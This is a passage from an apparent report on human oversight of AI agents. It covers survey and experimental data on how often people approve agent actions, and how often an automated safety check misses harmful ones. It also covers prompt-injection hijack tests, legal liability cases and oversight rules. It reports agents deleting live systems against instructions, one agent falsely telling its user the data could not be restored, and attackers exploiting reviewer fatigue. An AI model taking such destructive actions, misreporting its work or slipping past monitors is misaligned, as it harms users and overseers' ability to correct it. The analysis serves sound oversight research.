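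Wu and colleagues found no evidence that developers who delegate more supervise better, either by looking harder at the requests they still receive or by setting up more safeguards. They compared the autonomy developers gave in 11 kinds of work with how often those developers approved seven kinds of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 comparisons, more autonomy went with more of these approvals, and in none did it go with significantly fewer. Autonomy had no significant link with the use of safeguards. The data are self-reported, but people have little reason to exaggerate how carelessly they approve things.

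The same survey suggests that developers who review code carefully aren't necessarily careful about approving actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference too small to rule out chance. Reviewing the finished code cannot replace reviewing the actions, because an agent that reads a file of passwords or sends data to an outside service may leave no trace of it in the code.

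Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many stories they hear and how many prompts they click through. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

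### One dangerous command among the routine ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. As with the refund clerk, a high approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. Anthropic therefore ran a study, published in August 2026, in which it planted a dangerous command among the routine ones.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with the agent in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

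Auto mode uses another AI model to judge each risky action in place of a person. This model receives the user's requests and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence the decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

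The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Requiring commands to pass both would therefore have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, which is hardly better than the check alone. Someone who knows that software has already screened a command might look even less closely.

Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is what one would expect from older experiments on vigilance. Anthropic does not state whether it placed the dangerous command at random, so some of the decline may be because testers who get through 50 prompts differ from those who don't.

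In ordinary use, people reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of single commands. A rejected plan wasn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach. But users can judge a plan by whether it matches what they want. Anthropic's analysis of decisions fits this explanation, since people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. A single command is part of how the work gets done, which users have mostly left to Claude.

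#### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic sells the product it tested and advertises longer unattended runs as a benefit. A week after publishing the study, it made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers. The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. A developer connected to her employer's live database might read more carefully than someone paid to work through a test environment, or less carefully if she is in more of a hurry.

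Evidence from real projects is consistent with the experiment but harder to interpret. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people choose the mode themselves and may use manual approval for riskier work, and an AI model graded the sessions.

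The 89% figure depends on the kind of action the check has to catch. Anthropic's earlier test used 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. The check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, so its results did not come from simply refusing everything.

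The company wrote at the time that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approves every action carefully, and in August it still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its own experiment suggests that few people review that carefully. The programmer Simon Willison accepted that automated checking is safer than constant prompts, but noted that 11% of the harmful actions would still have gone through.

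### What other researchers found

Results from outside tests of auto mode depend heavily on the kind of task. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found it missed most of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic also had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attack the check with synthetic cases. Anthropic then strengthened the check, and its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether the agent could be hijacked by instructions hidden in material it read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. But fewer than one in 1,000 succeeded against those models with the permission checks switched off, so the test shows little about what auto mode adds.

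Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the experiment with the planted command. But two independent experiments also counted how many known errors people caught when an agent did the work.

| Experiment | Who supervised | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 unrequested actions among 18 | 59.6% |
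| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Faulty code that had passed its checks | 39% |

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Eleven of its actions were necessary for the tasks they had set, and seven went beyond those tasks, such as reading their bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. Tired developers facing rare dangers will probably do worse, because these participants had only 18 prompts to read, all in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of them. Some of the unrequested actions may have been reasonable to approve. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant telephone the airport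 to confirm a flight, and excluding that action raises the share blocked to 68%.

Yan let another group set limits in advance, as a person over the loop would. For each of four kinds of action (spending, sending, deleting and reading private information), they could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Those rules were weak limits, because they put off the decision until the assistant was about to act, and people then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Overall, the share they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people with no rules. Yan added some participants to this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

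In a third group, a model screened the actions and passed all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. A check that finds every suspicious action achieves much less if the decision then goes to a person inclined to approve. Auto mode avoids some of this loss by blocking the action and making the agent look for another way.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examined the finished work instead of the commands. Participants asked a coding agent to write short Python functions. In some tasks, the code contained a fault that the built-in checks did not detect. The researchers had warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults. After 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

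Participants with more programming skill fixed more of the hidden faults, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern matters for anyone choosing supervisors because practice at using an agent may not teach a person to catch its mistakes.

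Participants became more alert after an agent failed visibly, though perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are too small to show how long the effect lasts, but one good result may be enough to restore misplaced trust.

A better display may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new interface that spelled out what a task required and what the agent had assumed. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident in their answers, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

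Inspecting an agent's changes may be a better safeguard. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected "diffs", side-by-side listings of what the agent had altered, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and changes to live systems, though these developers may simply be more careful. Only 20% of the developers surveyed kept or audited a log of what their agents had done, so most would find it hard to work out how a failure happened.

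### When an agent damages a live system

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He reported in public posts that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes, and that it then wrongly told him he could not restore the data. Lemkin discovered the deletion himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

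#### Amazon's outage in December 2025

The public learned of Amazon's incident from the Financial Times rather than from Amazon. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December to a system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division. Engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes, and Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called this outage and another one "small but entirely foreseeable".

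Amazon published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The outage had affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon called the report of another AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that that event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

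The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why it was chosen. A person with the same rights could also have deleted the environment, but an ordinary tool would not have picked that remedy on its own. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is technically allowed to do from what the user intended, and Amazon's defence addresses only what the agent was allowed to do.

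Amazon attributed the incident to "user error" but did not identify who misconfigured the role. If somebody else had set the engineer's rights too broadly, calling it the user's mistake makes the engineer a moral crumple zone. Amazon then introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which supports a wider view of the cause. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had previously had an operator's permissions with no such review. An individual engineer could hardly be expected to supply a control that the company did not yet require.

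#### Wrong advice in March 2026

Amazon's next reported incident involved a recommendation. Its shopping website had four serious failures in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept customers from paying, seeing prices or opening their accounts. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document had linked the problems to the company's AI initiatives before someone deleted the reference.

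Amazon replied that the failures were unrelated, that only one involved an AI tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, the engineer made the decision and carried it out, as the clerk does when the refund software only makes suggestions, but the failure still happened. Checking the advice against the wiki would not have helped, because the wiki was wrong.

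The access restrictions that Amazon had tightened after December would be a poor defence against this mistake, because an engineer acting on bad advice uses rights he is supposed to have. It might help to correct the wiki, show how old a source is, or have a colleague who knows the system look at the change.

Amazon reportedly planned to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. According to Fortune, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the shopping site's technology, wrote in an internal email that a meeting would discuss this and other new safeguards. The email does not establish that Amazon put the rule into effect, and the company's public statement mentioned only that it had "updated internal guidance".

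Such a rule would have a more knowledgeable person review the change, and in Dissanayake's experiment the better programmers did catch more. It would also create a queue. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A senior engineer who had to approve the output of several juniors, each with an agent, would soon be in the same position as a developer facing her fiftieth prompt. If the rule covered only code written by an AI, it might also miss a case like the one in March, because an engineer who asked a tool for advice and then made the change by hand would not need a signature.

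## Court rulings and statutes on who answers for an AI system's acts

Amazon blamed its December outage on misconfigured access rights and did not suggest that the coding agent was responsible for the deletion. In a dispute over a few hundred dollars, Air Canada came closer to arguing that an AI system should answer for its own acts.

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt looked for a flight to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused it.

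In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

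Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which in Canadian law requires a duty of care, a misleading statement made carelessly, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one page over another, or why they should check one part of the site against the rest. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

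The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no information about how its chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. Because the standard was reasonable care, a company with evidence of thorough testing might have a better defence. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

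Companies are not always liable for false statements their chatbots make. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case over false information that ChatGPT gave a journalist. The journalist realised within about an hour and a half that the information was false, and in May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI.

### When a software agent buys the wrong goods

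Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than software companies do. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A person can be a company, but must be able to hold rights and owe duties, so a computer program does not qualify. The commentary to the *Restatement* treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated.

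American law on electronic transactions nevertheless uses the term "electronic agent". The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, applies it to a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Two such programs can make a contract even if no human knows about it. A federal law of 2000 also recognises these contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Both laws prevent a buyer from escaping a contract merely because no human clicked a button, but neither makes the program an agent in the *Restatement*'s sense.

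Suppose an office manager wants ten boxes of paper at $40 each, but whoever places the order buys 100, so the bill is $4,000 instead of $400.

| | A human assistant orders 100 boxes | A software agent orders 100 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Must she pay the shop? | Only if she gave him authority for such orders, or led the shop to think she had | Usually yes, because the order counts as hers |
| If she need not pay, can the shop claim from whoever ordered? | Yes, because he claimed authority he did not have | No, because software cannot owe anything |
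| Can she claim from whoever ordered? | Yes, because he disobeyed her instructions | No, though she may have a claim against the supplier |

The 1999 Act lets people cancel a mistaken order if they made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and got no chance to correct it. It would not help her, because her own program made the error. Her claim against the program's supplier would depend largely on their contract, which may limit damages as tightly as Doctronic's terms did for patients in Utah.

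She may also escape the contract if the shop knew, or had reason to know, that the order was a mistake. This is harder to establish when the shop's side is automated too. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority asked what the programmer had known when he wrote the program, and upheld the trades. That test suits a program with fixed rules better than an agent built on a language model, because the agent's developers may not know what it will do with a particular order.

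### Whether the user or the supplier enters the website

The office manager's agent may also shop on a site whose owner has forbidden it. Perplexity, an American AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of Amazon's online store. Comet did not identify the assistant to websites as an AI agent. Doing so would have allowed Amazon to block it.

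Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. A judge barred Perplexity's AI shopping assistant from Amazon's store in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether AI agents acting for users can legally access online platforms.

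The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that the assistant was a tool and not a person under this law, so either Perplexity or the user must have accessed Amazon. They decided it was the user, because the user's browser connected directly to Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers never did. They also applied the rule that courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution.

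In ruling on a temporary ban, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove unauthorised access on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort law, or whether greater control over the assistant would change the result. They noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for customers. On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

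The reasoning helps Perplexity but could hurt its users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon's store, she is also the obvious person to hold responsible for a mistaken order or a breach of the store's terms, even though she does not choose each click and the instructions come from Perplexity's servers. The ruling may also not protect the suppliers of some other agents, which use a browser on the supplier's computers and so would connect to Amazon directly from there.

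### California's ban on blaming the AI

When a software agent harms someone who never agreed to deal with it, the companies behind it cannot defend themselves in California by arguing that it acted on its own. A law known as AB 316 has barred that argument since 1 January 2026. The law's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, cited cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

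California's Civil Code bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm from asserting that the AI caused it autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). They may still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's fault. The state senate spelled out these limits in amendments on 2 September 2025 (California Legislature, 2025).

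Suppose the shop is sued by the honest customer whom the refund software reported to other shops as a fraudster. Under AB 316, the shop can't defend itself by saying that the software made the decision alone. It can still try to show that it took reasonable care, that the other shops refused her for a different reason, or that the software's supplier was at fault. The customer would still need to prove negligence or another legal ground for holding the shop liable.

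The law probably changes less than it seems to, because common law already treats software as an instrument. Its main effect may be to stop a defendant from arguing that the AI was an independent actor that broke the chain of causation. The defendant can still argue that no careful company could have foreseen what the AI did. Courts will have to tell these two arguments apart, which is harder when the agent is less predictable.

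Evidence of other people's fault may matter most when several companies contribute to an agent. Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that harm usually comes from a combination of poor data, excessive authority, ambiguous instructions and weak oversight, rather than from one defective part. Under AB 316, the model's developer, the firm that configured the agent and the business that used it can each blame the other two. A court might then divide the fault among them, as the Miami jury did between the driver and Tesla.

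### When a recommendation counts as a decision

A company that supplies only scores or recommendations can argue that its customer made the decision. The European Union's highest court rejected a version of this argument on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The agency told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the details as a trade secret.

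Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on people. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, express their view and contest the decision.

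SCHUFA maintained that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from either company, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it was calculated, could say it had decided nothing.

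The court therefore gave more weight to the score's influence on the result than to the bank's formal authority. But it set no threshold for that influence, so it is unclear how much independent review by a loan officer would make the decision hers. As with the refund clerk, a high rate of agreement with the score does not by itself prove that the officer has stopped deciding.

A phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the same court held that people in her position have a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula alone is not enough.

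#### Mobley v. Workday

American courts are considering a similar question about job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with anxiety and depression, applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs through employers' websites that used software from Workday. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

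American laws against job discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let part of the case continue on this basis. If Mobley's allegations were true, employers had delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting applicants, so Workday could be liable as their agent. Under this theory the agent is the company, not its software, which is consistent with the *Restatement*'s requirement that an agent be a person.

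Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. To show the gap that Workday's position would leave, she described a supplier that secretly designs a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated intentionally, so nobody would be liable if the law did not cover the supplier. By contrast, Chang notes, Lin would not treat the maker of a spreadsheet as an agent just because an employer used it to filter out people over forty.

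Lin's later orders have widened the case without deciding whether the tools discriminate. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for a nationwide group of older applicants to bring the age claim together. Workday had disclosed that its software processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. An order of 6 March 2026 attracted much comment, but Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* summarises its effect as "not much, carry on". The plaintiffs then rewrote some of their claims, and on 22 June Lin let those under Californian law proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* explains that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged a link to California by claiming that Workday designs and runs its screening tools there.

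Chang defends Lin's theory by arguing that the word "agent" in these laws has its common-law meaning, so the theory doesn't depend on federal guidance on AI in hiring, which the government withdrew in January 2025. The argument is weakest on control, which the *Restatement* requires, because employers can't inspect how Workday's software scores people. Chang answers that they keep a right of control because they can switch off features, override results or end the contract. But most business customers can end a supplier's contract, so that right does little to distinguish agents from ordinary suppliers. Lin's reasoning is also hard to reconcile with Chang's, since she thought it worthwhile to hold Workday separately liable partly because nobody alleged that its customers controlled it tightly.

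Some of Workday's products only recommend candidates to a recruiter. Chang would treat the supplier as an agent if recruiters almost never override the software. The SCHUFA ruling takes a similar approach to banks that rely heavily on a score. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have similarly defined an employer's agent as anyone who exercises a function traditionally exercised by the employer, including through an automated system.

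### Software as a product in the European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with injuries and damaged property, not refused loans or jobs. Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The previous directive, from 1985, left unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

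The new rules apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products, so for some years the same kind of accident may lead to different claims depending on when the software reached the market.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within the manufacturer's control. When judging whether a product is defective, courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects it.

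The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include parts of the EU's AI Act. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut each presumption.

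Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of loss:

| Loss caused by defective software | Covered? |
|---|---|
| Death, physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm | Yes |
| Damage to a person's home or belongings | Yes |
| A family's deleted photographs | Yes |
| A company's deleted customer database | No |
| Money spent on 90 unwanted boxes of paper | No |
| A refused job or loan, or a breach of privacy, without any of the covered losses | No |

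A patient injured by a faulty prescription program could therefore have a claim, but a European business that lost its live database, as Jason Lemkin did in the Replit incident, would instead have to rely on its contract with the supplier or on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in other claims over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

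## Rules that require trained human overseers

Liability rules determine who pays after an AI system causes harm. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on the design and use of AI, is meant to prevent some of the harm by requiring human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so a bank that uses AI to evaluate loan applicants will have to appoint people to oversee it.

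### What the AI Act requires of a bank

Suppose a bank buys software that scores loan applicants and recommends approval or refusal, and a loan officer makes the decision. The Act calls the software company the provider and the bank the deployer. A bank that developed its own software and used it under its own name would be both and have both sets of duties.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | Applies from |
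|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Provider | Design the software so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26 | Bank | Appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 27 | Bank | Assess the effects on people's rights before first use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 4 | Both | Support their staff's knowledge of AI | February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |

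The first three duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety laws already cover, they now start on 2 August 2028. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these fixed dates replaced a European Commission proposal that would have linked the start to readiness. The bank's deadline therefore holds even if the technical standards meant to spell out the duties are unfinished.

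Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows none in Article 14. The provider must still enable overseers to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
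- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene, or stop the software with a "stop" button or something similar

A screen that shows the loan officer only a score and a red light would make the third task very hard. The provider must also supply instructions stating how accurate the software is and what might make it less accurate. If the provider tested it mainly on salaried employees, for example, the officer needs to know that before she relies on its score for a self-employed plumber.

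Article 14 does not require a person to approve every loan, although the EU's privacy law separately restricts decisions made without any human involvement. The article sets a minimum number of reviewers only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities, and the system must record who they were. The Act sets no such minimum for credit software, but a bank can work out how many errors each officer catches only if it records who reviewed each application.

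Article 26 requires the bank to give the officer authority and support as well as training. A formal right to override the software may not be enough. If her manager demands an explanation only when she departs from the software's recommendation, she has less authority in practice than her job description suggests. Support presumably includes enough time to read the file, but the Act does not specify how much time that is or how the bank should establish that she is competent.

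Before using the software, the bank must also complete the assessment under Article 27 and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. The assessment has to describe how human oversight will work, but it does not have to include evidence that the overseers catch mistakes.

The amendments did change Article 4, on "AI literacy". Providers and deployers previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures "to support the development" of that knowledge, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. A&O Shearman calls this an obligation of means, which requires effort but not a result. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

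This should not lower the standard for the loan officer once Article 26 applies, because that article requires the competence her role needs. But Article 4 is the only one of the four provisions in force until December 2027, so until then a bank could meet its training duty under the Act with a course that some of its overseers fail.

### Singapore's voluntary framework for software agents

The AI Act's oversight rules cover software agents only when they count as high-risk systems. Singapore has published voluntary guidance specifically for organisations that use agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, issued the first version in January 2026 and version 1.5, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in May, after comments from more than 60 companies. The framework sets out what organisations "should consider", and the government's launch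 announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, also calls it guidance.

The framework separates what an agent can do from how freely it can decide what to do. An organisation can limit an agent's actions by restricting its tools, and its autonomy by giving it a fixed procedure to follow. IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces to instructions that the agent might ignore. A bank that does not want an agent to move money should block its access to the payment system, not just tell it not to make payments. IMDA also advises that nobody should be able to give an agent greater permissions than their own. That rule would probably not have prevented Amazon's outage in December 2025, because the employee involved already had broader permissions than expected.

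One of the framework's examples comes from Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC. Its AI agents read tax records, property documents and company reports, and draft a memo on where a customer's wealth came from. They cannot start work on their own or decide whether to accept the customer, so their output remains a recommendation. Staff check both the extracted figures and the final memo.

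Dayos, a business software company, delegates more to the agent that handles its internal IT requests. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but does not report how many mistakes its reviewers found or missed.

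IMDA recommends that organisations divide duties before deploying an agent. Senior managers decide what it may be used for, product teams build, test and monitor it, security teams set the minimum protections, and users report faults and complete their training. Contracts with suppliers should settle who is responsible for matters such as security and performance. If a supplier will not reveal enough about its agent, the organisation should consider limiting the agent's use, for example by keeping sensitive data away from it.

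The framework suggests human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and anything else the user has chosen to approve personally. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and a reviewer may have to give written reasons before deciding on a high-risk action. If the system cannot reach a supervisor, it should not take the action. The refund shop works this way in its approval setting but not in its veto setting.

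#### Checking the people who check

IMDA's January version already recommended regular audits of whether human oversight was working. The May version added measures of how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. IMDA warns that a low rejection rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, and that a quick response may be a sign of fatigue.

Rejection rates and response times don't show whether reviewers reject the right recommendations. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. One reviewer rejects those 20, while another rejects 20 at random and catches 0.4 of the wrong ones on average. Both have a rejection rate of 2%, and the second can match the first's response times by leaving each request open for a while. To tell them apart, an organisation has to plant errors among the recommendations, as the refund shop's manager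 could, or have someone reliable check the cases again.

The framework recommends that employees who use agents in their own work be trained in how agents commonly fail, with regular refreshers. IMDA also wants organisations to identify the core skills of each job and give people enough practice to keep them. New staff have traditionally learned on the simple tasks that agents now take over. If nobody can do the work by hand, it will stop whenever the agent stops working.

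### Autonomy that an agent has to earn

The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a separate document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It mainly lists research priorities for AI safety and describes itself as "not a policy document". A companion report sets out ten principles for managing the risks of software agents, the last of which is human oversight.

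The principle assumes that people cannot approve every action an agent takes over a long task, so they should make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Between those points they can watch the agent, review its work in batches, or have another AI system help check it. An agent that proves reliable may then work with fewer approvals, so that its autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". If several agents pass work among themselves, whoever runs the coordinating system should make sure that oversight covers the whole chain.

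A few hundred cases without an error do not rule out rare but serious mistakes, and the principle does not specify how long an agent's record must be. The companion report also covers the agent's reliability more fully than the overseer's. As an agent improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare errors. An organisation that relaxes its checks because of a good record may therefore be relying on reviewers who have become less likely to catch the remaining errors.

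Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that approval requests are already wearing people down. They cite Google DeepMind researchers who expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by flooding reviewers with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials were free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and others required human involvement to be "meaningful".

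He starts from the claim that governments depend on this human involvement to make algorithms acceptable. That is less true of the AI Act than of many other policies. The Act also regulates high-risk systems' accuracy, data and security, so a bank with good overseers would still have a legal problem if its software were inaccurate. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met those requirements.

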